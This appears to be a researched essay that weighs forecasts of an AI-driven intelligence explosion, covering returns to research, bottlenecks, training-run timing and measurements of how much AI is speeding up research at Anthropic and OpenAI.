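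Learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the exact values of all the other inputs together would remove only 24 per cent. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements could change the result a great deal.

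The high capability return is less certain than it looks, because it assumes that only the length of a task makes it hard for AI. Deciding which experiment to run may take an expert an hour and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. If a few such tasks can't be automated for years, the share of tasks left to people will stop shrinking and the capability return will fall towards zero. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even when both returns are above 1. On the other hand, the model may understate what AI could do if it chose research directions better than any person, because it counts this only as a gain in efficiency.

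Tasks left to humans can delay the point at which AI becomes slightly better than the best people at AI research, perhaps by years. They are a poor reason to expect slow progress after that, because a system that is better at AI research as a whole can, by definition, do nearly all of the work that matters. Limits on compute and data would remain, and Tadepalli says that studying fully automated research would need a different model.

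### Data and feedback

Language models first learned mostly from text on the internet and from examples written by people. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

Automatic checking avoids both problems where it works. A model can write thousands of programs, run them and learn from the ones that pass a test, and it can do the same with mathematical problems whose answers a computer can check. Parts of AI research also suit this method, because an AI agent can change how a small model trains, see whether the model learns faster and keep the changes that help. In biology, by contrast, a system that proposes a drug may have to wait for tests on cells, animals or patients, which are slow and expensive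 and often give ambiguous results.

AI research does not fit entirely into the first group. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a post from April 2025, argues that good data matter more than new algorithms and that finding such data is messy work. The developers of a model called Tülu 3 found that a small set of artificial examples about following instructions also improved the model's mathematics. The post calls this a lucky find, because researchers could not have reached it by improving a score step by step. But with enough compute, AIs doing research could test far more combinations of data than people can, and might make such lucky finds more often.

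Economists and AI researchers disagree about how serious the shortage of data is. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's view that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, and a study by Ho and others suggesting that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data. Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering of internet text to help only once, whereas AI systems might keep adding new problems for models to practise on.

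If automatic checking remains essential, AI could improve rapidly at software, mathematics and AI research while progress elsewhere stays slow. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would give people more time in some fields, but not necessarily in those that matter most for control. Hacking, for example, could improve as quickly as programming, because a computer can easily check whether a break-in has succeeded.

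### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that many small obstacles will add up. He expects each round of self-improvement to lose some of its gains to them, so progress would look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

One argument that progress could be held back is that AI can optimise one number much more easily than it can build a good model. An AI agent can lower a model's error rate on a test, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once, and improving one can damage another. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. During the 2017–2022 boom in "AutoML", software that searched automatically for better model designs, many people expected it to transform research, but it never changed Lambert's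 own job.

Lambert also expects companies to run out of useful work for more agents. A researcher may gain a great deal from three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Lambert expects AI systems that manage other agents to face the same problem. Finally, people still decide who gets the company's compute, and they are unlikely to give billions of dollars' worth of it to experiments that no person oversees.

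These points rest on what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but the growth equation already includes them in β, and the losses from crowded research in λ. A measured r above 1 would already account for both, at least at the scale of past research. Lambert's argument adds most on questions where past data are a poor guide, such as how well millions of similar agents would coordinate, or how far a better test score reflects a better researcher.

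In a long comment on Lambert's 2025 post, a reader who expects a software intelligence explosion replied that the messiness of research affects when AI will match the best researchers, not what happens afterwards. On this view, automating programming alone speeds up research only about three to five times, and the much larger gains come from systems that also beat people at the messy parts, including work on data. This is a strong answer to the claim that AI lacks a researcher's judgement, because a slightly superhuman system has that judgement by definition, but it does not address who controls the compute. That friction would last until companies chose to remove it, and people would keep some control until then.

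### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues describe how progress could be limited if AI speeds up only some parts of AI research. Suppose that training a model consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Each time AI doubles the efficiency of that process, the process needs half as much compute. The first doubling makes the whole job 1.33 times as efficient, the second brings the total to 1.6 and the third to 1.78. The total never reaches 2, however many doublings follow, because the other process still needs as much compute as before.

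Progress could also stall because the part that AI improves is close to a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double that use. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration only temporarily. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as in running models more efficiently, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model.

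The start of a growth spurt could look the same to people inside a company as the start of an explosion. To tell them apart, managers would need to know which parts of the work were improving and how much further each could improve. A spurt that had stopped could also resume once AI learned to improve the part holding back the rest. If a spurt were large enough to take AI from slightly to vastly superhuman before it ended, people would have no more time to respond than in an explosion.

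### Software and hardware together

Bottlenecks matter less if AI also speeds up the supply of what is scarce. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how progress in one field of research speeds up progress in others. Better software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research. Research also raises economic output, which pays for more research.

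Two fields can accelerate together even if each would slow down alone. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in either software or hardware speeds up progress in that field by 0.6 per cent and in the other by 0.5 per cent. If only software improves, each 1 per cent improvement speeds up its progress by just 0.6 per cent, so its percentage growth rate falls. If both improve by 1 per cent, progress in each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, which is more than the improvement itself, so their growth rates rise.

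Chan and colleagues report that, in this model, sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle trigger an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. As in Tadepalli's model, the outcome depends on how quickly the share of work left to people shrinks. But nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they would hold research back, so the model does not show that an intelligence explosion is likely.

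In earlier work, Tom Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill informally put the chance that software progress could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent. They gave about 65 per cent for improvements in chip technology and about 80 per cent for the loop in which AI helps to produce more chips. They considered acceleration more likely still if all three worked together.

The feedback loops that seem most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest, because they depend on new chips and factories. If compute limits software progress and only new hardware can remove that limit, an explosion could still happen, but people would have much more time to see it coming and respond.

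## How quickly could one improvement follow another?

A company can put better software to work much sooner than better chips, but AI systems still have to design, train and test a successor before it can help with the next round of improvement. Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time*, borrowing biologists' term for the average age of parents when their children are born. A great many rounds could fit into a few weeks if each is much shorter than the one before, but at most four fit into a year if rounds never get shorter than three months.

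### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) gives an early calculation of how quickly one improvement might follow another. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that this pace depended on the number of computer scientists, so once there were as many artificial ones as human ones, the cost would halve every two years. Cheaper computing would make it possible to run more artificial computer scientists, who would make computing cheaper still.

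In Solomonoff's equations, the artificial workforce becomes infinite on a date that depends on how much people spend on it. If they spend enough each year to match the whole human computer science community at the initial price, this takes less than five years. At a hundredth of that spending, it takes more than 21. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought that with a middle level of spending, the workforce would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in 11 years. He compared the effect to introducing relativity, cars, aeroplanes, lasers and large computers in a single year.

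In Ord's simpler version of the idea, AI systems design faster chips and then run on them, so each doubling of chip speed also doubles the speed of the AI systems designing them. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The total never exceeds four years, however many doublings follow.

This version assumes that AI can keep halving the time each doubling takes, however short it already is. The twenty-first doubling would take one minute, in which the AI systems would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips. The table shows what happens if the time halves until it reaches a minimum and then stays there.

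| Shortest possible doubling | Improvement after four years | Further improvement in the fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 8 times | 2 times |
| Three months | 32 times | 16 times |
| One month | 64 times | about 4,100 times |
| One week | 256 times | about 4.5 quadrillion times |
| No minimum | infinite | – |

Any minimum time per improvement rules out infinitely many improvements in a finite period, but a minimum of one week would hardly make the process manageable. Physical limits would presumably stop the process before the end of the fifth year.

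### Why improvement in rounds never reaches infinity

Most forecasts use a growth equation in which improvement is continuous and every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. Ord points out that real feedback comes in steps. When a microphone picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to arrive, so the volume rises in steps too short to notice. In AI research, a step can last months.

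Suppose that every round takes three months, but the gains grow. The first round makes the software twice as good as it was before, the second four times, the third 16 times and the fourth 256 times. After one year the software is 32,768 times as good as at the start, and this growth would eventually overtake any exponential curve. But it can't reach infinity by any date, because only a finite number of rounds fit before then and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

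Ord proves that improvement in rounds reaches infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds take a finite total time and their combined gains grow without limit.

Suppose the first round of improvement takes 12 months. If each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into 24 months. If the *n*th round instead takes 12/*n* months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the total time grows without limit, so AI never completes infinitely many rounds. But it still completes 100 rounds in just over five years and 10,000 in just under ten.

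This result depends surprisingly little on the size of the gains. If the length of the *n*th round is proportional to 1/*n*, the system's ability does not become infinite in a finite time, even if every round multiplies it by an astronomically growing factor. If the rounds shorten slightly faster, in proportion to 1/*n*^1.01, it can do so even if each round adds less than the one before.

People could lose control of AI without its improvement ever becoming infinite, so the theorem does not settle whether improvement would be too fast. It is more useful as a warning about measurement. If a company's AI improved by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, the usual equation would suggest a date at which progress becomes infinite. Ord shows that this pattern has no such date, but if it continued for a year, the AI would still be about 310 times as good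 as at the start.

An average doubling time does not show how long each round of improvement takes. A 16-fold improvement in a year has an average doubling time of three months, whether it comes from one year-long round or four three-month rounds. People who test each new system would have one chance to notice a problem in the first case and four in the second.

Ord thinks there is very probably a minimum time that each round of AI improvement can take, and describes how an explosion might then unfold if each round improved AI by the same percentage. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially, as it does now. As AI takes over the research, rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. Once rounds are as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, AI approaches some limit and progress levels off. That limit might be well below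 the greatest possible intelligence. For example, the best possible neural network may be much less capable than some other kind of program running on the same chips.

### How long real rounds take

AI research contains several feedback loops, and their lengths differ enormously.

| What changes | Approximate length of a round |
|---|---|
| Instructions and tools around a model | Seconds to days |
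| Further training of an existing model | Hours to weeks |
| A new model trained from scratch | Three months or more for the training run alone |
| New chips and data centres | Years |
| A new method of making chips | Decades |

An AI agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but if a task takes several hours, checking whether the new instructions help with it takes at least that long. Ord expects the gains from repeating this process to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Better instructions can help a model use the abilities it has, but they are only a small part of what makes a better researcher.

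Further training changes the model itself. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company could avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model, but they say it is unclear how far this can go. The large gains that Forethought attributes to improvements after the main training run lend the idea some support. Each gain in a long series would need new ideas, and the underlying model's design might eventually limit further progress.

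Training a model from scratch allows much larger changes, such as a new design or different training data. New chips can improve all the other loops, but AI could speed up chip design more easily than the construction of chip factories.

These loops also affect one another. A new model gives the faster loops new material to work on, so a company might make rapid gains for a few weeks after each training run and then slow down until the next. In that case, the slower training loop would largely determine the pace over a year.

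The interval between product releases is a poor measure of generation time, because a company can work on several models at once. It might release one every month even though each took a year to go from first idea to finished system. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

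### The need to retrain

Tom Davidson concluded that the need to retrain AI models from scratch would delay a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it. He was examining the objection that even brilliant researchers would have to wait three months for each new model to finish training. His analysis, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), was published by Forethought, which describes it as a rough research note.

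Better algorithms can shorten training. When a company doubles the efficiency of training, it can train a more capable model in the same time, or an equally capable one in half the time. Halving the time works only if the company can still keep all its chips busy during the shorter run.

Davidson's central estimate was that software must double five times before software research becomes twice as fast. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also halve the training time, which takes one more doubling. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, a delay of about 20 per cent. Retraining slows the most extreme scenarios much more. If one doubling of software would otherwise have been enough to double the pace, retraining raises the number to two. With the exponents that Chan and colleagues use, the number of doublings needed rises from about 2.6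 to 3.6.

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which AI takes over research suddenly, before anyone has shortened the training runs. In the model, software research is already about ten times as fast as it was in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before the model's equations reach infinity, which stands in for whatever limit would end the explosion in reality.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
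|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining triples the length of the explosion when the first training run takes 100 days. The simpler calculation puts the increase at only 20 per cent because it assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs as AI gradually took over the research. If AI took over suddenly, people would therefore have less warning, but retraining would delay the explosion more. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs become shorter beforehand or AI systems can improve a great deal without retraining.

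The spreadsheet has no minimum length for a training run, but Ord expects there to be one. Cutting a run from 100 days to about three would use up a 32-fold gain in efficiency without making the model more capable. Cutting it to one hour would use up a 2,400-fold gain. Companies might find it worthwhile to cut runs to three days but stop well before one hour, because testing a new model would by then take longer than training it.

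### Work that has to wait for other work

Training is slow partly because a model learns in a sequence of steps, each starting from the result of the last. Trammell calls the length of such a sequence its serial depth. With more chips, a company can run more sequences at once, but it needs faster chips or better methods to finish any one sequence sooner.

With unlimited chips, a company could in principle skip the chain of improvements by trying every possible model at once and keeping the best, but there are far too many possible models for this to work in practice. A model with 10 trillion parameters, each either 0 or 1, would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Trammell calculates that a device storing them all with present technology would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

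Research often has to be done in sequence, because the result of one experiment determines which to run next. Suppose a project needs 20 experiments in a row, each lasting a week and each with two possible results. A laboratory that waits for every result needs 20 weeks. It could save time by running both possible next experiments along with the current one. But to finish ten steps in a week, it would have to run 1,023 experiments at once, nearly all of them irrelevant. Running about a thousand times as many experiments at once would thus make the project only ten times as fast. Good judgement would help more, since a researcher who can predict most results needs to run fewer experiments in advance.

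Trammell expects that when AI systems replace people, the number of researchers who can usefully work at once will jump. Companies can then raise that number further with better tools, such as Anthropic's system for running teams of agents, but finding those tools is itself research and takes time.

Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably lead to an explosion, and objects mainly to forecasts of its timing. AI could also speed up research without adding researchers, because each system could become better at judging which ideas are worth trying, and so shorten the chains.

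### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

In their 2025 forecast, Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60 per cent chance that an explosion driven by software alone would deliver more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would deliver more than ten. A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent pace, which includes gains from more and better chips, even though the model holds the amount of hardware constant.

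They drew values for three inputs at random from wide ranges and calculated the outcome for each combination.

| Input | Range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 times | Judgement about what a huge AI workforce could do with the same compute |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | Past progress in computer vision |
| How far software can improve before reaching its limits | 10^6 to 10^16 times | Comparison with the human brain, and interviews about how far AI could surpass it |

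The distance to the limits is the most speculative input. Davidson asked various people how AI could become more efficient than the brain and how large the gains might be. He later agreed with a reader that the range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

The forecast's headline probabilities seem to depend mostly on the initial speed-up. Suppose that software supplies half of recent AI progress and that r is exactly 1, so research gets faster once and then stays at that pace. A sixfold speed-up would deliver three years of total progress in one year, and a twentyfold speed-up would deliver ten. If the speed-up is equally likely to fall within each doubling between 2 and 32, it has a 60 per cent chance of exceeding 6 and a 17 per cent chance of exceeding 20. These probabilities are almost the same as the forecast's, even though they assume no acceleration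 after the initial speed-up. Someone who expects a shortage of compute to keep the initial speed-up near two should therefore doubt the forecast, even if they accept that r is above 1.

The forecast also uses a continuous equation, which leaves out the time needed to produce each new generation of models. If each training run took three months, a company could complete at most four in a year. To make ten years of progress in that year, each new model would have to be two and a half years ahead of the last. Three years of progress would need jumps of only nine months each, so this objection is much stronger against the 20 per cent estimate for ten years of progress than against the 60 per cent estimate for three.

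Ord argues that the most extreme kind of explosion is harder to achieve than earlier models implied, but warns against taking this as reassurance. AI that made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress every year and many of the same dangers. At that pace, the progress from GPT-2 in 2019 to the systems of 2026 would have taken about eight and a half months.

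## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

By October 2026, Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, and AI was probably the main reason. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, reached this estimate after eleven weeks of work at the company. AI companies' own figures are often much higher because the companies mostly count code and completed tasks, which can grow much faster than research advances.

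### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reported many of the company's internal measurements in June 2026. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from a few per cent in early 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

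In March 2026 the company also polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat smaller. Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. For example, in April Claude made more than 800 fixes that together made one kind of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But no company would have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes were presumably worth much less than four years of an engineer's usual work.

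*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 report by Favaro and Wright cited by Chan and colleagues, found that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August. This is a rapid change, but it still leaves people closely involved in about three quarters of the work. If AI did its 26 per cent instantly and gave no help with the rest, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to about 1.35 times.

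OpenAI published similar figures the same month in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company says it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over a working year. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day.

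OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than people worked. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Eight hours spent on a failed approach count as much as eight hours spent solving the problem.

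OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The company's compute had grown a great deal over the same period, so AI may explain only part of the increase. OpenAI believes agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but it expects overall progress to be slower than these figures might suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

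### From more code to faster research

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated how much more productive Anthropic's researchers would be if they really produced eight times as much useful code. He assumed that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model of this situation, productivity rises by

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

The exponent is the share of time that researchers used to spend on code. The gain barely depends on how well code substitutes for other work, staying between about 2.7 and 2.9 times across a wide range of assumptions. If code is a poor substitute, researchers gain little from extra code and move their time to other tasks. They would then have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding more than 20 times as fast, which would have freed a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute,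 they spend more time on it, so a smaller speed-up explains the extra code.

The assumption that each line is as useful as before matters more. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, although this estimate was very uncertain. If Anthropic's code has become equally verbose, eight times as many lines is equivalent to about 4.4 times as much code as before, and the estimated productivity gain falls to about two times. Researchers may also be building tools they would not have bothered to write by hand, or coding more because it has become more fun. Kwa settled on an estimate of about 2.5 times and stressed that others at METR disagreed with him.

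More productive researchers still need compute for their experiments. Kwa uses a rule Ryan Greenblatt proposed, in which the speed of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and on compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make research only 1.77 times as fast. To double its speed, they would have to be about 3.5 times as productive.

By the same rule, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would have made research about 2.1 times as fast. But in April 2026 the company said the speedup from AI was "well short of" a doubling. Either the staff overestimated their gains or extra labour helps even less than the rule assumes.

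There is good evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the trial is a reason to distrust surveys. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that an outside organisation run such surveys. Redwood is most interested in the views of employees who know exactly which kind of productivity gain the question is about.

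Repeating the trial has become difficult. Many developers now refuse to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and METR (2026) found that 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. A trial that lacks the most enthusiastic users and the tasks best suited to AI will probably underestimate the benefits of AI, whereas surveys may overestimate them.

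Anthropic has already run into new bottlenecks. People cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and employees come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. An automatic reviewer now also reads every proposed change. When Anthropic tested it on old code, it found about a third of the bugs that had caused past failures on the company's website. The company would still need another way to catch the rest.

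### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Measuring how quickly the models themselves improve avoids many of these problems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took this approach. A small team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on staff, compute and the performance of released and unreleased models. The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

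According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. One possible explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic's index understated how good its earlier models were, in which case the company's progress has sped up less than it seems. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

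A faster rise in scores does not prove that AI is speeding up research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and long before agents wrote most of the code. A new research idea can therefore roughly double the pace without AI speeding up its own development. METR's comparison starts from the faster pace after April 2024.

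METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa had calculated almost the same figure, 1.77, four months earlier from the amount of code. The agreement gives both estimates some support, but both rest on uncertain assumptions and concern the same company.

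Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other AI developers move faster. Even with full access to that evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how far the estimate applies to messier work.

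Anthropic's estimates also rose during 2026. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public August report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

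Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI research from accelerating further over the next year. But METR did not measure whether each improvement in AI was now bringing the next one sooner, and research can be twice as fast as before without still accelerating.

### Tasks on which AI already beats people

AI is already far better than skilled people at some parts of AI research. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again, and the result must still pass the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could make it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

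Anthropic warns that companies should not expect a 52-fold gain in their real training runs. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program is, and engineers have already spent years optimising the code for their largest models. The comparison with people is more informative. In one year, AI went from slightly worse than a skilled person given a working day to 13 times better on this measure.

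AI has also beaten people at a more open-ended problem. Safety researchers want to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they study a version of the problem in which a weaker AI model supervises the training of a stronger one. They expect the stronger model to perform at worst only as well as its supervisor, and at best as well as if it had learned from correct answers. They measure how much of the gap between these two results a method closes.

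In April 2026, two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week, while a team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings. They worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or a little over $22 an hour. Two people working normal weeks would have spent about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as much working time, and the result does not show that one agent is better than one researcher. This hardly matters for a company, because it can start more agents at once.

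The agents' solution also failed to transfer cleanly to models as large as those the company sells. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents had a clear score to improve. A method that raises the score in a small experiment may depend on details that change in a larger one. When that happens, someone has to notice and decide whether to abandon the method, repair it or study a different problem.

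The result still matters for the argument that control must come first, which assumes that people can't work out how to control AI while it is rapidly improving, even with its help. Here AI sped up a safety research experiment by a large factor. If such results also held for larger models, work on control could speed up along with other AI research. So far, however, the speed-up is clearest where a computer can score the answer, and no one can easily score whether a very capable system is trustworthy.

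### Research judgement

What researchers call judgement or taste includes choosing the right problem, deciding which results to believe and knowing when to give up. Anthropic tried to measure one part of this, choosing what to do next. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and lost time. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step.

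Anthropic compared AI models' suggestions for a researcher's next step with the step the researcher chose, deliberately picking moments when the researcher chose badly. The best model's suggestion was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

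These results suggest that the models were still worse than the researchers overall. A model that wins 64 per cent of comparisons after bad human choices and 20 per cent after good ones would win more than half overall only if people chose badly more than two thirds of the time. The judge could see which human choices had led to trouble and which had worked, and this may have distorted both results. The improvement over five months is probably more reliable than either percentage.

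The division of labour is similar in everyday use. Anthropic found that in sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. OpenAI's agents also produce very little text about high-level planning, though this is weak evidence, because an important decision may take only a sentence. People also still correct the agents often. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, over the previous six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successfully completed agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

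Anthropic argues that judgement may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Major new ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at this kind of work. Judgement may also improve, as other abilities that AI once lacked have done. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026, although Claude again judged the results. But people still chose the goals for most of these tasks.

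AI has been superhuman at some research tasks for months, and no runaway has followed. This refutes the loosest version of the argument, that being slightly better than people at any important part of AI research is enough to cause a runaway. A system that can make a training program run 52 times as fast has helped make research at Anthropic perhaps twice as fast, because people still do much of the other work. The stronger version, that a system slightly better than people at AI research as a whole would be enough, is untested because nobody has built such a system.

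### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues used the available data to estimate whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or chips. They asked how much research productivity must rise for this to happen each time a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three numbers:

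returns to research effort × rise in research productivity per point × 6.5 > 1

They set r, the first number, at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs both seemed to be tripling every year. The 6.5 means that each doubling of software efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. They inferred this figure from how much scores rise with training compute, assuming that better software has the same effect. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives a threshold of about 15 per cent per point. At that rate, one doubling of software efficiency adds enough points to roughly double research productivity, which is what an r of 1 requires.

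To estimate the actual rise, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that scores 16 points lower. They assumed that the older model did not make researchers more productive. For the newer one, they used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for 2026. This works out to a rise of about 9 per cent per point. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach the threshold.

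The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average, because it relies on the staff's own estimates and leaves out the compute that research also needs. If research as a whole was 1.77 times as fast, as Kwa estimates, the average rise was less than 4 per cent per point. But an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the rise per point has changed recently. According to Kwa, Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and eight times that spring. If productivity followed a similar path, the latest points raised it more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the rise per point to be growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

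The threshold is just as uncertain. The table shows how it changes with different growth rates, keeping the 6.5 constant.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Yearly growth in research inputs | Rise in productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |
| 10 times | 5 times | 11% |

Some estimates put the growth in software efficiency at tenfold a year. If research inputs were still tripling, the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, below the estimated rise of 9 per cent. But research inputs may be growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on coding agents compared with staff and experiments, so it is hard to tell which row is most accurate.

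Cunningham and colleagues describe the calibration as very rough, and two of them say in a separate note for METR that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calibration is reasonable evidence that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration in mid-2026, but poor evidence about how soon it might. Productivity could rise most steeply when AI takes over the last tasks that people do, so the return could be below the threshold today and well above it by the time AI is slightly better than the best researchers. It could also fall back below the threshold after a temporary period of faster growth.

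### What forecasters and researchers expect

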